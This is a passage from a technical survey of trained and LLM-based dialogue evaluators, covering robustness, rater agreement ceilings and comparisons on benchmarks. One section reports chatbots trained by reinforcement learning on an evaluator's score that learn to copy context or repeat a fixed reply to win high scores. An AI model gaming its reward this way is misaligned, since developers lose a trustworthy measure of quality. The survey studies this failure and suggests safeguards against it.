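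Yuan and colleagues also argue that evenly spread scores make an evaluator more robust, meaning that a small change to the text hardly alters how it ranks replies. They measure this by $r_s$, the Spearman correlation between the scores before and after the change. If the change shifts the scores by $\lambda$, their theorem says that

$$E(r_s) \le 1 - \frac{6\,E(\lambda)^2}{n^2-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of replies. The two sides are equal only when the scores are spread perfectly evenly from 0 to 1.

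When a reply's score rises by 0.01, it overtakes every reply scored between its old and new values. That is about 10 replies if 1,000 scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but it could be up to 500 if half of them lie between 0.99 and 1.

The formula contains a mistake, because the proof measures changes in rank as fractions of the total number of replies, whereas Spearman's formula measures them in places. Correcting this gives a bound of about $1 - 6E(\lambda)^2$ for large $n$, and an even distribution is still best.

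But evenness alone can't cause robustness, because Spearman correlation is unchanged by any rescaling that preserves order. A developer could convert every score to its percentile, using the same conversion before and after the change to the text. The scores would then be perfectly even, but each reply would still move by as many places as before. Stretching part of the scale by a factor of $k$ divides the number of replies per unit of score by $k$ but also multiplies $\lambda$ by $k$, so the two effects cancel.

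The argument therefore also assumes that the disturbances stay the same size when the scores are more spread out. In an example from the paper, the disturbance grew, though BCR still helped. Without BCR, changing the reply to "Did you look in the mirror?" from "yeah i did" to "yes i did" moved USR's score only from 0.995 to 0.999, but moved the reply from the 83rd percentile to the 99th. With BCR, the same change moved the score three times as far, from 0.744 to 0.732, but the reply fell only to the 81st percentile.

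Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the disturbance can differ between evaluators, but they report that its average barely changes between those built on the same pretrained network. If so, their assumption roughly holds in those cases, but this depends on how the networks behave after training and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The BCR experiments show a small gain in robustness. Deleting 15% of the words in the context and replacing others with synonyms lowered the correlation with human ratings by 0.010 to 0.016 for the original GRADE and USR, and by 0.004 to 0.005 after training with BCR. Losses that produced more even scores were generally more robust too. However, changing the loss or the examples also changes what the network learns, so these results don't show that the spacing of the scores caused the gain.

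### Overconfidence and DEnsity

A classifier is trained only to find a boundary between real replies and negatives. An unfamiliar reply can lie far from that boundary on the side of the real replies, and the classifier will give it a very high score. In one conversation, a shop assistant asks "Do you want beef or lamb?" and a chatbot answers "Sticks, please." People rated this reply 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but USR's retrieval model gave it 0.96.

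The example is from Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DENSITY*, who propose to score a reply by how typical it is of human conversation. Their evaluator, DEnsity, starts with a BERT network that learns to pick the real reply out of 16 or 20 candidates. The network reads the context and the reply together and produces a feature vector $h$. After training, a program computes this vector for every real pair in the corpus and finds the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary together. The score of a new reply is

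$$s = -(h-\mu)\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)^\top$$

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reply is from the average real one, relative to how much real replies vary in that direction. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A reply 2 units from the mean on the first feature scores $-4$, while one only 0.5 units away on the second scores $-25$. In practice, Park and colleagues use the square root of the distance, which doesn't change the ranking.

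To pick the real reply from a list, the network only has to compare replies to the same context, so real context-reply pairs from different conversations may have quite different feature vectors. DEnsity therefore adds a contrastive loss, which moves the vectors of real pairs closer together and further from those of mismatched pairs.

These are the Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Test set | DEnsity | USR's retrieval model | USL-H |
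|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, ratings from Zhao and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| PersonaChat, ratings from Mehri and Eskenazi | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| DailyDialog, *GRADE* ratings | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| ConvAI2, *GRADE* ratings | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

DEnsity did best on all four sets, but the three evaluators had trained on the same corpora the test conversations came from. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the evaluators would work on new corpora, where unfamiliar replies should be a bigger problem.

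The distance also needs the contrastive loss to be of much use. On the first test set, the distance had a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with the loss, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary classifier score from the same network. Without the loss, the distance fell to 0.47 while the classifier stayed at 0.53. On the *GRADE* ratings for DailyDialog, the distance was ahead by about 0.02 with or without the loss, a small difference on 300 replies.

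Park and colleagues note that DEnsity gives confidently high scores to replies that people rate above 0.8, so it is poorly suited to choosing the best of several good replies. This may partly explain why its correlations were at most 0.11 on the newer chatbots that Feng and colleagues tested.

Research on images suggests a more basic problem. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that training doesn't push a classifier to learn features it doesn't need to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. A dog picture got a larger distance than a picture from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. The classifier's confidence is no more reliable, since it can be high for unfamiliar inputs and low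 for familiar but ambiguous ones.

If this carries over to dialogue, DEnsity will miss faults that its network didn't have to detect during training. Rejecting random lines doesn't require features for truth or politeness, so a false or rude reply on the right topic could look typical. A witty reply could also lose points for being unusual.

### Which qualities the scores follow

Raters often judge several qualities, and an evaluator's scores can correlate with some much better than others. The RoBERTa evaluator, for example, had Pearson correlations of 0.68 with relevance but only 0.09 with grammar. One reason is that it was trained on ratings of appropriateness, which Zhao and colleagues found to have a correlation of 0.91 with the relevance ratings but only 0.37 with the grammar ratings. If the evaluator's scores matched the appropriateness ratings apart from some unrelated error, their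 correlation with grammar would be about $0.64 \times 0.37 = 0.24$, where 0.64 is their correlation with appropriateness. With 90 test replies, the 95% confidence interval around the observed 0.09 runs from about −0.12 to 0.29, which includes 0.24.

MAUDE's correlation with ratings of whole conversations also varies widely between the qualities rated, with an average of 0.24. The conversations were with 28 versions of a chatbot, and Sinha and colleagues used ratings adjusted for how strict each rater was. The table gives Spearman correlations for MAUDE, the simpler evaluator without a recurrent network, and RUBER's unreferenced half.

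| Rated quality | MAUDE | Simpler evaluator | RUBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquisitiveness | 0.728 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Fluency | 0.370 | 0.443 | 0.322 |
| Interestingness | 0.240 | 0.135 | 0.275 |
| Engagingness | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| Making sense | 0.208 | 0.256 | 0.000 |
| Listening | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.061 |
| Humanness | 0.095 | 0.129 | 0.057 |
| Avoiding repetition | −0.035 | −0.039 | 0.093 |

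MAUDE's average depends heavily on inquisitiveness, and falls to 0.17 across the other seven qualities. MAUDE was trained to recognise fitting replies, so it is surprising that its scores track inquisitiveness much better than making sense. All three evaluators show this pattern, which suggests that their shared training data is the cause. Perhaps many of the machine-generated negatives were stock statements about the speaker, such as "I am a teacher", and the evaluators learned to prefer questions.

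The result for repetition is easier to understand, because a line that the chatbot has already used may still fit what the other person has just said. MAUDE's negatives include replies with repeated words, but none that repeat a line from earlier in the conversation. Sinha and colleagues show a conversation in which MAUDE failed to detect repeated utterances. BCR's medium-quality negatives are earlier lines of the conversation, so training on them might help correct this fault.

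An evaluator's results on one quality don't always carry over to another test of that quality. Yeh and colleagues found that GRADE and USR did well on coherence in the HolisticEval set but poorly on the coherence of whole conversations in FED. They suspect that the two groups of raters understood "coherence" differently.

### Long contexts and whole conversations

Many evaluators in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, including USR, GRADE and MAUDE, did worse on replies with longer contexts. The researchers suggest this is because these evaluators were trained on short dialogues and because BERT's pretraining favours links between nearby sentences. They credit DEB's steadier results to its training on Reddit conversations. USL-H's results were also steady, perhaps because part of its score depends on whether the reply is a grammatical utterance.

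However, the replies being compared differ in chatbots, raters and topics as well as context length. Yeh and colleagues grouped replies by context length, in bands of ten utterances. The datasets with short contexts average one or two utterances and include the GRADE, HolisticEval and PredictiveEngage ratings. The longer contexts come mainly from PersonaChat, TopicalChat and FED, which average 9 to 12. Length can't be the only factor, since USR had a correlation of 0.42 on TopicalChat, where contexts average 236 words, but only 0.12 on FED, where they average 87. Scoring the same replies with full and shortened contexts would better isolate the effect of length.

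Rating a whole conversation is a different task from rating a single reply. For FED, Mehri and Eskenazi had five workers answer nine questions about each reply and eleven about the conversation. One of the eleven was about how well the chatbot recovered from errors, which can't be judged from one reply.

Yeh and colleagues found that Spearman correlations with these conversation ratings were 0.15 for USL-H, 0.06 for USR, 0.01 for DEB, −0.07 for GRADE and −0.28 for MAUDE. DynaEval, which learns from damaged conversations, reached 0.55. But on the 2,200 longer conversations in DSTC9, DynaEval's correlation was only 0.10, and no evaluator exceeded 0.14.

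Park and colleagues got much better results on FED by scoring every turn and averaging the scores. USR's retrieval model reached 0.39 and DEnsity 0.43, compared with 0.83 for a human rater. The retrieval model is only one part of USR, but the gap between 0.39 and 0.06 suggests that how turn scores are combined also matters. With 124 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 0.43 is about 0.28 to 0.57, so DEnsity isn't clearly worse than DynaEval.

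An average over turns gives every reply the same weight, but one contradiction may ruin the whole conversation for the user. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2022) tried to model how single turns relate to the whole conversation. Their evaluator, SelF-Eval, learns from dialogues automatically scored at several levels rather than only as right or wrong. *FineD-Eval* (2022) instead trains a separate conversation-level evaluator for each rated quality.

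### The ceiling set by disagreement among raters

Even a perfect evaluator can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. Suppose that $m$ people rate each reply, that two of them correlate at $\rho$ on average, and that their errors are independent and equally large. The highest correlation that an evaluator can reach with their average rating is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

RUBER's nine volunteers correlated with each other at 0.49 when rating the retrieval chatbot's replies, so the highest correlation a metric could reach with their average rating is 0.95. RUBER reached 0.46, which is close to the agreement between two volunteers but less than half of that maximum.

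Mehri and Eskenazi reported agreement figures for each quality when they introduced USR. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply, after a trial round in which the group discussed and revised the instructions. The table shows the Spearman correlations on PersonaChat and approximate ceilings calculated from the formula.

| Rated quality | Between two raters | Ceiling with three raters | USR's retrieval model |
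|---|---|---|---|
| Uses knowledge | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Overall quality | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Maintains context | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Natural | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Interesting | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

The true ceilings are probably a little lower, because the agreement figures include the real next lines, which Mehri and Eskenazi left out when testing USR. Even so, disagreement among the raters explains only a small part of the gap. The retrieval model does best on context and the use of knowledge. It falls well short on naturalness and interest, although the raters agreed enough on both to allow a much better result.

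The raters agreed least on whether replies were understandable, with a correlation of 0.30. Nearly all of the replies were understandable, and the exceptions depended on what each rater knew, such as that "cod" can stand for the game Call of Duty. A low correlation can therefore mean that the replies varied little in how understandable they were.

The five specific qualities seem to cover nearly everything the raters cared about. When USR's regression used people's own ratings of these qualities, its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the overall ratings, though the same people gave both sets of ratings. When it used automatic scores instead, the correlation was only 0.42 on TopicalChat. USR's weakness is more in how it measures each quality than in which qualities it measures.

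Some disagreement between raters is a matter of taste, but the ceiling formula counts it as error. When Mehri and Eskenazi fitted a separate regression for each rater, one rater's overall scores depended most on whether a reply was natural, and another's on whether it used the supplied fact. An evaluator with a single overall score can't match both. Mehri and Eskenazi suggest adjusting the weights for individual users. Mehri and colleagues recommend asking people to compare chatbots instead of rating them, since comparisons are more robust, and then testing whether an evaluator produces the same ranking.

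## Poor replies that receive high scores

The correlations reported so far mostly come from replies that people and chatbots produced without any attempt to raise the evaluator's score. But when developers train a chatbot on the score, or keep whichever version scores highest, they favour replies that score well for any reason, including replies that people would reject.

### Why copying and stock replies can score well

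Suppose that a chatbot answers by repeating the other person's last line. A long line may occur only once in a corpus of a million utterances, so its chance of being a random negative is $q = 0.000001$. If people repeat such a line back once in 10,000 replies, then $p(r|c) = 0.0001$ and the ideal score with $k=1$ is

$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001 + 0.000001} = 0.99$$

People rarely repeat a whole sentence from the conversation when they reply, but that sentence is even less likely to appear in other conversations, where the negative examples come from. Even a perfectly trained classifier would therefore give a high score to a reply that copies it.

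Real networks estimate the ratio from patterns such as shared words. If a reply shares a content word with its context in 40% of real pairs and 5% of mismatched ones (invented figures), a shared word multiplies the odds that the pair is real by eight. Random negatives include hardly any replies that share too many words with their context.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on PersonaChat with a BERT model trained on random negatives. It ranked the real reply first among ten candidates 91% of the time when the other nine were random. Replacing one of the nine with a line from the context lowered this to 82%. The paper seems to have swapped two column headings, since the figures are impossible as labelled. Training on mask-and-fill negatives raised the 82% to 87%.

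All the trained versions also tended to make the opposite error, giving low scores to good but indirect replies, such as "It is supposed to rain this week" in response to a concert invitation.

In *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that a BERT model trained to choose the next reply tended to choose a line closely related to the conversation over the real next line. They added three training tasks: finding where a removed utterance belongs, spotting an utterance from another dialogue, and finding which of several shuffled utterances came just before the last one. On the Ubuntu corpus, the model's accuracy at picking the correct reply from ten candidates rose only from 82.0% to 84.3%.

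In theory, stock replies should score lower. "Fine by me" got only 0.56 in the earlier example because it often appears as a random negative. But this protection depends on how developers draw the negatives. *Strategy of the Negative Sampling for Training Retrieval-Based Dialogue Systems* (Nugmanova, Smirnov and colleagues, 2018) treats frequent stock negatives as a waste of training data and samples more evenly across different replies. With 10,000 distinct replies, fully even sampling would lower $q$ for "Fine by me" from 0.04 to 0.0001 and raise its ideal score from 0.56 to 0.998. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* leaves short generic replies out of the negatives, which has a similar effect.

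Evaluators trained on human ratings can also give poor replies high scores. Lowe and colleagues point out that people often rate generic replies highly because they suit many contexts, and that a model trained to predict those ratings will do the same.

### Training a chatbot to raise the score

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, searched for such weaknesses automatically. They took the chatbot Blenderbot and trained it by reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's score as the only reward. The chatbot replies to a context, the evaluator scores the reply, and the program changes the chatbot's weights $\theta$ in the direction

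$$A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(r \mid c)$$

Here $P_\theta(r \mid c)$ is the chatbot's current probability of giving reply $r$ in context $c$, and the advantage $A$ is the reply's score minus the expected score. Replies that score better than expected become more likely.

For every combination of evaluator and corpus, Deriu and colleagues did ten runs of 7,500 updates each and analysed the one with the highest score. The chatbot nearly always ended up copying parts of the context, giving one fixed reply whatever the context, or filling a fixed template with words from the context.

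On DailyDialog, the attack against MAUDE settled on the reply "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one test conversation, this reply followed a remark about a business meeting and scored 0.99. On the same corpus, the attack against USR's combined score settled on a template in which the speaker was not sure about something copied from the context.

The table gives average scores for the evaluators that learn at least partly from random negatives. "Plain copying" is a separate test in which the reply is a copy of the context. USR's combined score is on a different scale from the others.

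| Corpus | Evaluator | What the chatbot learned | Score | Plain copying | Human replies | Blenderbot before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | MAUDE | Fixed reply | 0.985 | 0.921 | 0.898 | 0.664 |
| DailyDialog | USR, retrieval | Copying | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.928 | 0.440 |
| DailyDialog | USR, combined | Template | 7.09 | 9.43 | 7.90 | 4.95 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | MAUDE | Fixed reply | 0.976 | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.820 |
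| EmpatheticDialogues | USR, retrieval | Copying | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.891 | 0.935 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | USR, combined | Template | 7.24 | 9.62 | 7.61 | 7.65 |
| PersonaChat | MAUDE | Fixed reply | 0.933 | 0.898 | 0.951 | 0.844 |
| PersonaChat | USR, retrieval | Fixed reply | 0.977 | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.847 |
| PersonaChat | USR, combined | Copying | 7.54 | 8.93 | 7.51 | 6.80 |

The learned strategy scored below human replies in three of the nine cases: MAUDE on PersonaChat, and USR's combined score on the other two corpora. These exceptions are weak evidence of robustness. Plain copying beat human replies on USR's combined score in every corpus, so the training had failed to find a higher-scoring strategy. The MAUDE figure of 0.933 is for the chatbot's most common reply, which made up 70% of its output. The trained chatbot averaged 0.98, above the human 0.951.

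The figures for human replies on DailyDialog and EmpatheticDialogues may be wrong. They match those of a retrieval chatbot on five of the six scores in the study, which looks like a copying error in the paper's tables. Raters gave that chatbot and the human replies almost the same marks, about 1.8 out of 2, so the comparison is still with good replies even if the figures are the chatbot's. The PersonaChat figures don't have this problem.

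### An evaluator trained against attacks

ATT, another evaluator in the study, was built to resist this kind of attack. In *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained it in repeated rounds to distinguish human replies from machine-generated ones. In each round, they tuned a fresh copy of a chatbot to fool the evaluator, then retrained the evaluator on the replies from all rounds so far. After about 30 rounds, its accuracy stayed above 75% even under a new attack.

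In Deriu and colleagues' tests, ATT gave very low scores to replies that copied the context. ATT's repeated training rounds probably don't explain this, because Gao and colleagues' ordinary classifier, trained without them, recognised copying 97.7% of the time, slightly more often than ATT did.

Blenderbot could still fool ATT. On PersonaChat, a string of exclamation marks, numbers and swear words scored 0.813, while human replies averaged 0.002. ATT was trained on Reddit, and its near-zero scores for human replies suggest that it already worked badly on PersonaChat. Even so, 30 rounds of attacks by one chatbot did not make ATT robust to attacks by another.

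### Adding one fault at a time

Reinforcement learning finds extreme failures. In *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, Khalid and Lee (2022) looked for more ordinary ones by altering real replies in a controlled way and checking whether the score fell. They used 100 altered replies for each type of change in each corpus.

Of the evaluators in the study, DialogRPT is the closest to one trained with negative sampling. It learned mainly from Reddit votes and reply counts, but one component learned to tell human replies from random ones. For comparison, the table includes HolisticEval's context-coherence score, which uses the probability that the language model GPT-2 assigns to the reply. Each figure is an error rate, the share of cases in which the score did not fall by more than a small threshold.

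| Change to the reply | DialogRPT, Reddit | DialogRPT, DailyDialog | HolisticEval, DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a random line or a later one | 13% | 30% | 46% |
| Wrong pronouns | 66% | 48% | 8% |
| Wrong names | 64% | 60% | 49% |
| Contradicts the context | 72% | 78% | 26% |
| Repeats the other speaker's answer first | 91% | 98% | 1% |
| Repeats its own words or phrases | 90% | 86% | 2% |
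| Unnatural synonyms | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Dull reply, or an earlier line repeated | 53% | 48% | 78% |

DialogRPT did best at rejecting replies taken from elsewhere, especially on Reddit, where it had been trained to do this. It did worst when the altered reply kept the original words and added more from the context. Most of those replies scored higher than the originals. When a reply repeated its own words, the scores more often stayed about the same.

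HolisticEval made almost the opposite errors. GPT-2 gives a low score to replies that keep repeating the same words, because such text is improbable, but a dull reply such as "I don't have a good answer to that" is quite probable and so scores higher.

The error rates are approximate. Khalid and Lee checked 250 altered conversations by hand, and the alteration had worked in only 84% of them, so some of the "errors" may be correct scores. They also tested alterations that should leave the score unchanged, such as natural paraphrases, and DialogRPT failed on 35% to 44% of these. This second test is needed because an evaluator that penalises every change would also have a low error rate on harmful ones. A third evaluator, trained to predict user satisfaction, gave nearly everything the same score, so it passed most tests for unchanged scores and failed nearly all the others.

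Khalid and Lee suspect that USR and RUBER have similar faults, but tested neither. They recommend adding examples of bad conversational behaviour to the training data, which is what adversarial negatives are meant to do.

### Does agreement with people bring robustness?

Deriu and colleagues also collected human ratings. USR's retrieval model had Spearman correlations of 0.52 to 0.61 with the ratings of single replies, among the highest in the study, yet it was almost completely vulnerable to copying. ATT resisted copying but had correlations of only −0.10 to 0.39.

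On PersonaChat, the retrieval model's average scores ranked seven chatbots in the same order as human ratings did. But a bot that only copied the context would have come first, scoring 0.925, while the best of the seven scored 0.879.

In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli and colleagues (2025) studied the question directly on DailyDialog and TopicalChat. They compared how closely evaluators agreed with human ratings of content, naturalness, relevance and, where it applied, the use of supplied facts. They then tried four attacks on UniEval, which answers yes-or-no questions about a reply, and PromptEval, which asks large language models for ratings: putting a speaker label before the reply, giving a fixed reply, giving an ungrammatical reply and repeating the context. They included DialogRPT only in the comparison with human ratings.

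Evaluators that agreed with people about equally well could score the attacks differently, so closer agreement did not reliably bring more robustness. The problem seems to extend beyond plain next-reply classifiers like RUBER's unreferenced half, since neither UniEval nor PromptEval is one.

Zhao and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2020. Responding to Sai and colleagues, who had found a "magic response" that consistently got high scores from ADEM, they wrote that they had found none for their RoBERTa evaluator. They describe no search, so it is unclear how hard they looked. An evaluator without a magic response could also still give high scores to copied contexts.

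The three later studies don't show whether the RoBERTa evaluator gives poor replies high scores, because none of them tested it. Vasselli and colleagues used the human-rated replies from the same 2020 paper, but not its evaluator. The evaluator learned from ratings of flawed chatbot replies as well as from random negatives, so it may reject some bad replies that USR accepts. But its scores hardly correlated with ratings of grammar, so it might give ungrammatical replies high scores. Deriu and colleagues' method needs only a score for each context and reply, so researchers could apply it to this evaluator too.

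### Using the scores to compare and train chatbots

These attacks are not a reason to discard the scores when comparing chatbots that nobody has tuned to the evaluator. USR's retrieval model ranked the seven PersonaChat chatbots correctly despite being easy to fool. A sensible precaution is to include two dummy chatbots in the comparison, one that copies the context and one that always gives the same friendly reply. If either beats a real chatbot, the developer should read the replies before trusting the ranking.

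The risk grows when developers use the score to choose among many versions of a chatbot, even if they don't train on it. Sai and colleagues found poor replies with high ADEM scores just by searching existing tweets.

Training a chatbot directly on the score is much riskier. In one of Deriu and colleagues' runs, the average score rose steadily from 0.78 to 0.92 while the share of identical replies went from zero to 94%. Their test is harsh, since it rewards only the score and reports the best of ten runs. A gentler procedure might stop before the replies become identical, but a developer couldn't tell from the evaluator's score when to stop.

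Deriu and colleagues used simple counts to measure how often the chatbot gave its most common reply, how varied its words were and how much it copied from the context. Fixed cutoffs on these measures identified the strategy in 72% of cases. They missed the rest mainly because the chatbot varied its stock reply slightly, so people still need to read samples during training.

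## How trained evaluators compare with language-model judges and reward models

Since 2023, many researchers have scored replies by prompting a large language model instead of training an evaluator. Such an LLM judge needs no negatives or dialogue corpus, because its developers have already trained it for general use. The prompt can also name the quality to rate, so the same model can score relevance and interestingness in separate calls. An evaluator trained on negatives gives a single score, which reflects whatever separates real replies from the negatives.

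### Thirty models on twelve test sets

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, used two kinds of prompt. They told ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Bison to rate each reply from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and averaged five runs. Open models followed such instructions less reliably, so the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply is relevant to the context, and computed

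$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.10, the score is 0.75.

The study covers 30 models and 12 rated test sets, six of single replies and six of whole conversations, and adds GPT-4 where human ratings exist. These are the average Pearson correlations with human ratings of single replies for GPT-4 and three of the better models:

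| Model | Relevance | Specificity | Interestingness | Understandability | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| PaLM-2 Bison | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Tulu-13B (open) | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

Many of the sets lacked human ratings for some qualities, so the researchers used GPT-4 to fill them in. When GPT-4's ratings are included, ChatGPT's correlation for specificity rises from 0.41 to 0.58 and PaLM-2's from 0.32 to 0.56. Only FED had human ratings of specificity, so the correlations may have risen because the other sets are easier. But LLMs' ratings may also match each other more closely than they match people's, which is a reason to distrust any test of LLM judges that uses another LLM's ratings.

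Results varied a lot between models of similar size. Tulu-13B averaged 0.44 over the five qualities and Vicuna-13B only 0.30, though both are versions of Meta's LLaMA-13B further trained on different instructions.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any small trained evaluators, but other studies also used some of their test sets. FED is the only set with human ratings of whole conversations, and GPT-4's scores on it had a correlation of 0.74 with overall quality. DynaEval, the best trained evaluator in the comparison by Yeh and colleagues, had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 on FED conversations.

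GPT-4 appears to judge single replies better than BCR, the BERT evaluator trained with medium-quality examples. Three of the six single-reply sets in the GPT-4 test overlap with sets used to test BCR, whose Pearson correlations on them averaged 0.40. GPT-4 averaged 0.68 across all six. If it had done no better than BCR on the three shared sets, it would have had to average about 0.95 on the other three. That is hardly possible, because the raters of one of those three correlated with each other at only about 0.3. Two of the shared sets have 60 more replies in the GPT-4 test, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

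### A closer result on coherence

Yuan and colleagues compared BCR directly with G-Eval, an evaluator that prompts GPT-4. They used the six *GRADE* sets, each with 150 replies from one chatbot, and took the average of 20 GPT-4 scores per reply. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Test set | BCR | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, generated | 0.416 | 0.448 |
| DailyDialog, retrieved | 0.487 | 0.448 |
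| ConvAI2, generated | 0.642 | 0.513 |
| ConvAI2, retrieved | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, generated | 0.341 | 0.296 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, retrieved | 0.372 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.463 | 0.443 |

Each evaluator was ahead on three sets, and without the generated ConvAI2 replies the averages would be 0.427 and 0.430, so the two are tied. That is still a good result for a network with 110 million parameters. The *GRADE* raters judged coherence with only two earlier utterances as context, which is close to what negative sampling trains an evaluator to do. The sets on which GPT-4 was far ahead have longer contexts and ratings of overall quality.

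### LLM judges on altered replies

Zhang and colleagues also altered replies from DailyDialog and PersonaChat and counted how often a judge's score fell by more than a threshold, which was 0.3 for random replies and 0.2 for the other changes. They did not include GPT-4 in this test.

| Change to the reply | PaLM-2 Bison | ChatGPT | Tulu-13B | Baize-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a random reply | 62% | 39% | 42% | 4% |
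| Contradicts the context | 53% | 10% | 52% | 21% |
| Wrong names | 39% | 16% | 27% | 10% |
| Repetition | 13% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Dull reply, scored for interestingness | 43% | 11% | 26% | 0% |

The threshold makes the random-reply results hard to interpret, including the very poor results of judges that correlate well with human ratings. A judge whose scores fall in a narrow range fails the test even if it always ranks the random reply lower. MAUDE's average score gap between real and random replies on PersonaChat was 0.29, so it would often fail too, even though it was trained to reject such replies.

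Language-model judges can also miss factual errors. In *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested judges on questions with only one right answer. The film director Wim Wenders comes from Düsseldorf, but ChatGPT's consistency scores were 0.9 out of 1 for a reply naming Munich and 0.85 for one naming Stuttgart. Missing knowledge can't be the only cause, because in another test the prompt included a description of a video showing one man, and ChatGPT still gave 0.9 for consistency to a reply saying there was "not only a single man in the room".

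Evaluators trained on random negatives have the same weakness, but an LLM judge can improve as its underlying model gains knowledge. ChatGPT from 2023 is weak by current standards.

### Two competitions with newer chatbots

At DSTC11 in 2023, LLM judges and trained evaluators scored the same hidden replies, many of them from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3. The organisers, Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues, ran one task in three languages and another on paraphrased English. For the second task, the table gives average Spearman correlations on single replies for entries whose design was described.

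| Entry | What it uses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Team 4 | Trained multilingual evaluators and ChatGPT | 0.49 |
| Team 6 | Prompted LLMs, or a small network on top of an LLM's features | 0.42 |
| Team 7 | Trained multilingual encoders | 0.38 |
| Organisers' baseline | Similarity to the previous line, plus a language-model score | 0.34 |
| Team 3 | Several metrics and LLaMA-65B with examples in the prompt | 0.27 |

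Team 4 also won the multilingual task, with 0.49 against 0.37 for Team 7 in second place. It combined its trained evaluators with ChatGPT, using weights learned from rated development data. The ranking uses each team's best entry, so it does not show how much the trained evaluators or ChatGPT contributed. Team 3 also used an LLM but did worse than the baseline.

On whole conversations in paraphrased English, the baseline beat Team 4 by 0.48 to 0.30, though the test included only 59. In the multilingual task, Team 4 beat the baseline by 0.69 to 0.50. The Spanish part of that average comes from only three conversations, and without it Team 4's lead is wider, at 0.62 to 0.35.

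DSTC12, in 2025, tested evaluators on conversations between students and six chatbots from late 2024. The organisers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, partly to encourage efficient designs. According to the *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, the organisers' baseline, which prompted Llama-3-8B, had the best average correlation over ten qualities, at just 0.17. Team 1 reached 0.15 with entries that included prompted models and a regression model trained on human ratings, and Team 2 reached 0.14 by prompting Qwen2.5-7B.

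Even these averages are inflated, because the organisers ignored the sign of each correlation in case a team had reversed a scale. For example, the baseline's correlation of −0.11 with ratings of trust counted as 0.11. If the signs are kept, the averages are 0.12 for the baseline, 0.06 for Team 1 and 0.09 for Team 2, so Team 2 moves ahead of Team 1.

The highest correlations for single qualities were 0.39 for avoiding repetition, 0.38 for overall quality and 0.37 for curiosity. With 120 conversations, a correlation must exceed about 0.18 to be statistically significant. Only 10 of the 30 correlations do, although the organisers describe most of them as significant. The organisers also found that every evaluator ranked the chatbot from Mistral much higher than people did.

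None of the described DSTC12 entries was trained on negative samples, so the competition gives no direct evidence about evaluators that are. The size limit also excluded the strongest judges. But the low correlations show that small LLM judges, too, have trouble evaluating recent chatbots.

### SLIDE, a small evaluator joined to a large model

Zhao and colleagues designed *SLIDE* to combine the strengths of a small evaluator and an LLM judge. The small evaluator is a DistilBERT network. Contrastive training moves the vectors of good replies towards the context and those of adversarial negatives away from it. Its score is

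$$S = 1 - s_d + s_p$$

where $s_d$ is the rescaled distance between reply and context, and $s_p$ is a classifier's probability that the reply is good. With $L$ as the LLM's score, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } S \ge 0.5 \\ L & \text{if } S < 0.5 \text{ and } L < 0.5 \\ (S+L)/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reason for this rule is that the two models make different mistakes. These are their accuracies on DailyDialog++, with equal numbers of good replies and adversarial negatives:

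| Model | Good replies accepted | Adversarial negatives rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small evaluator | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |

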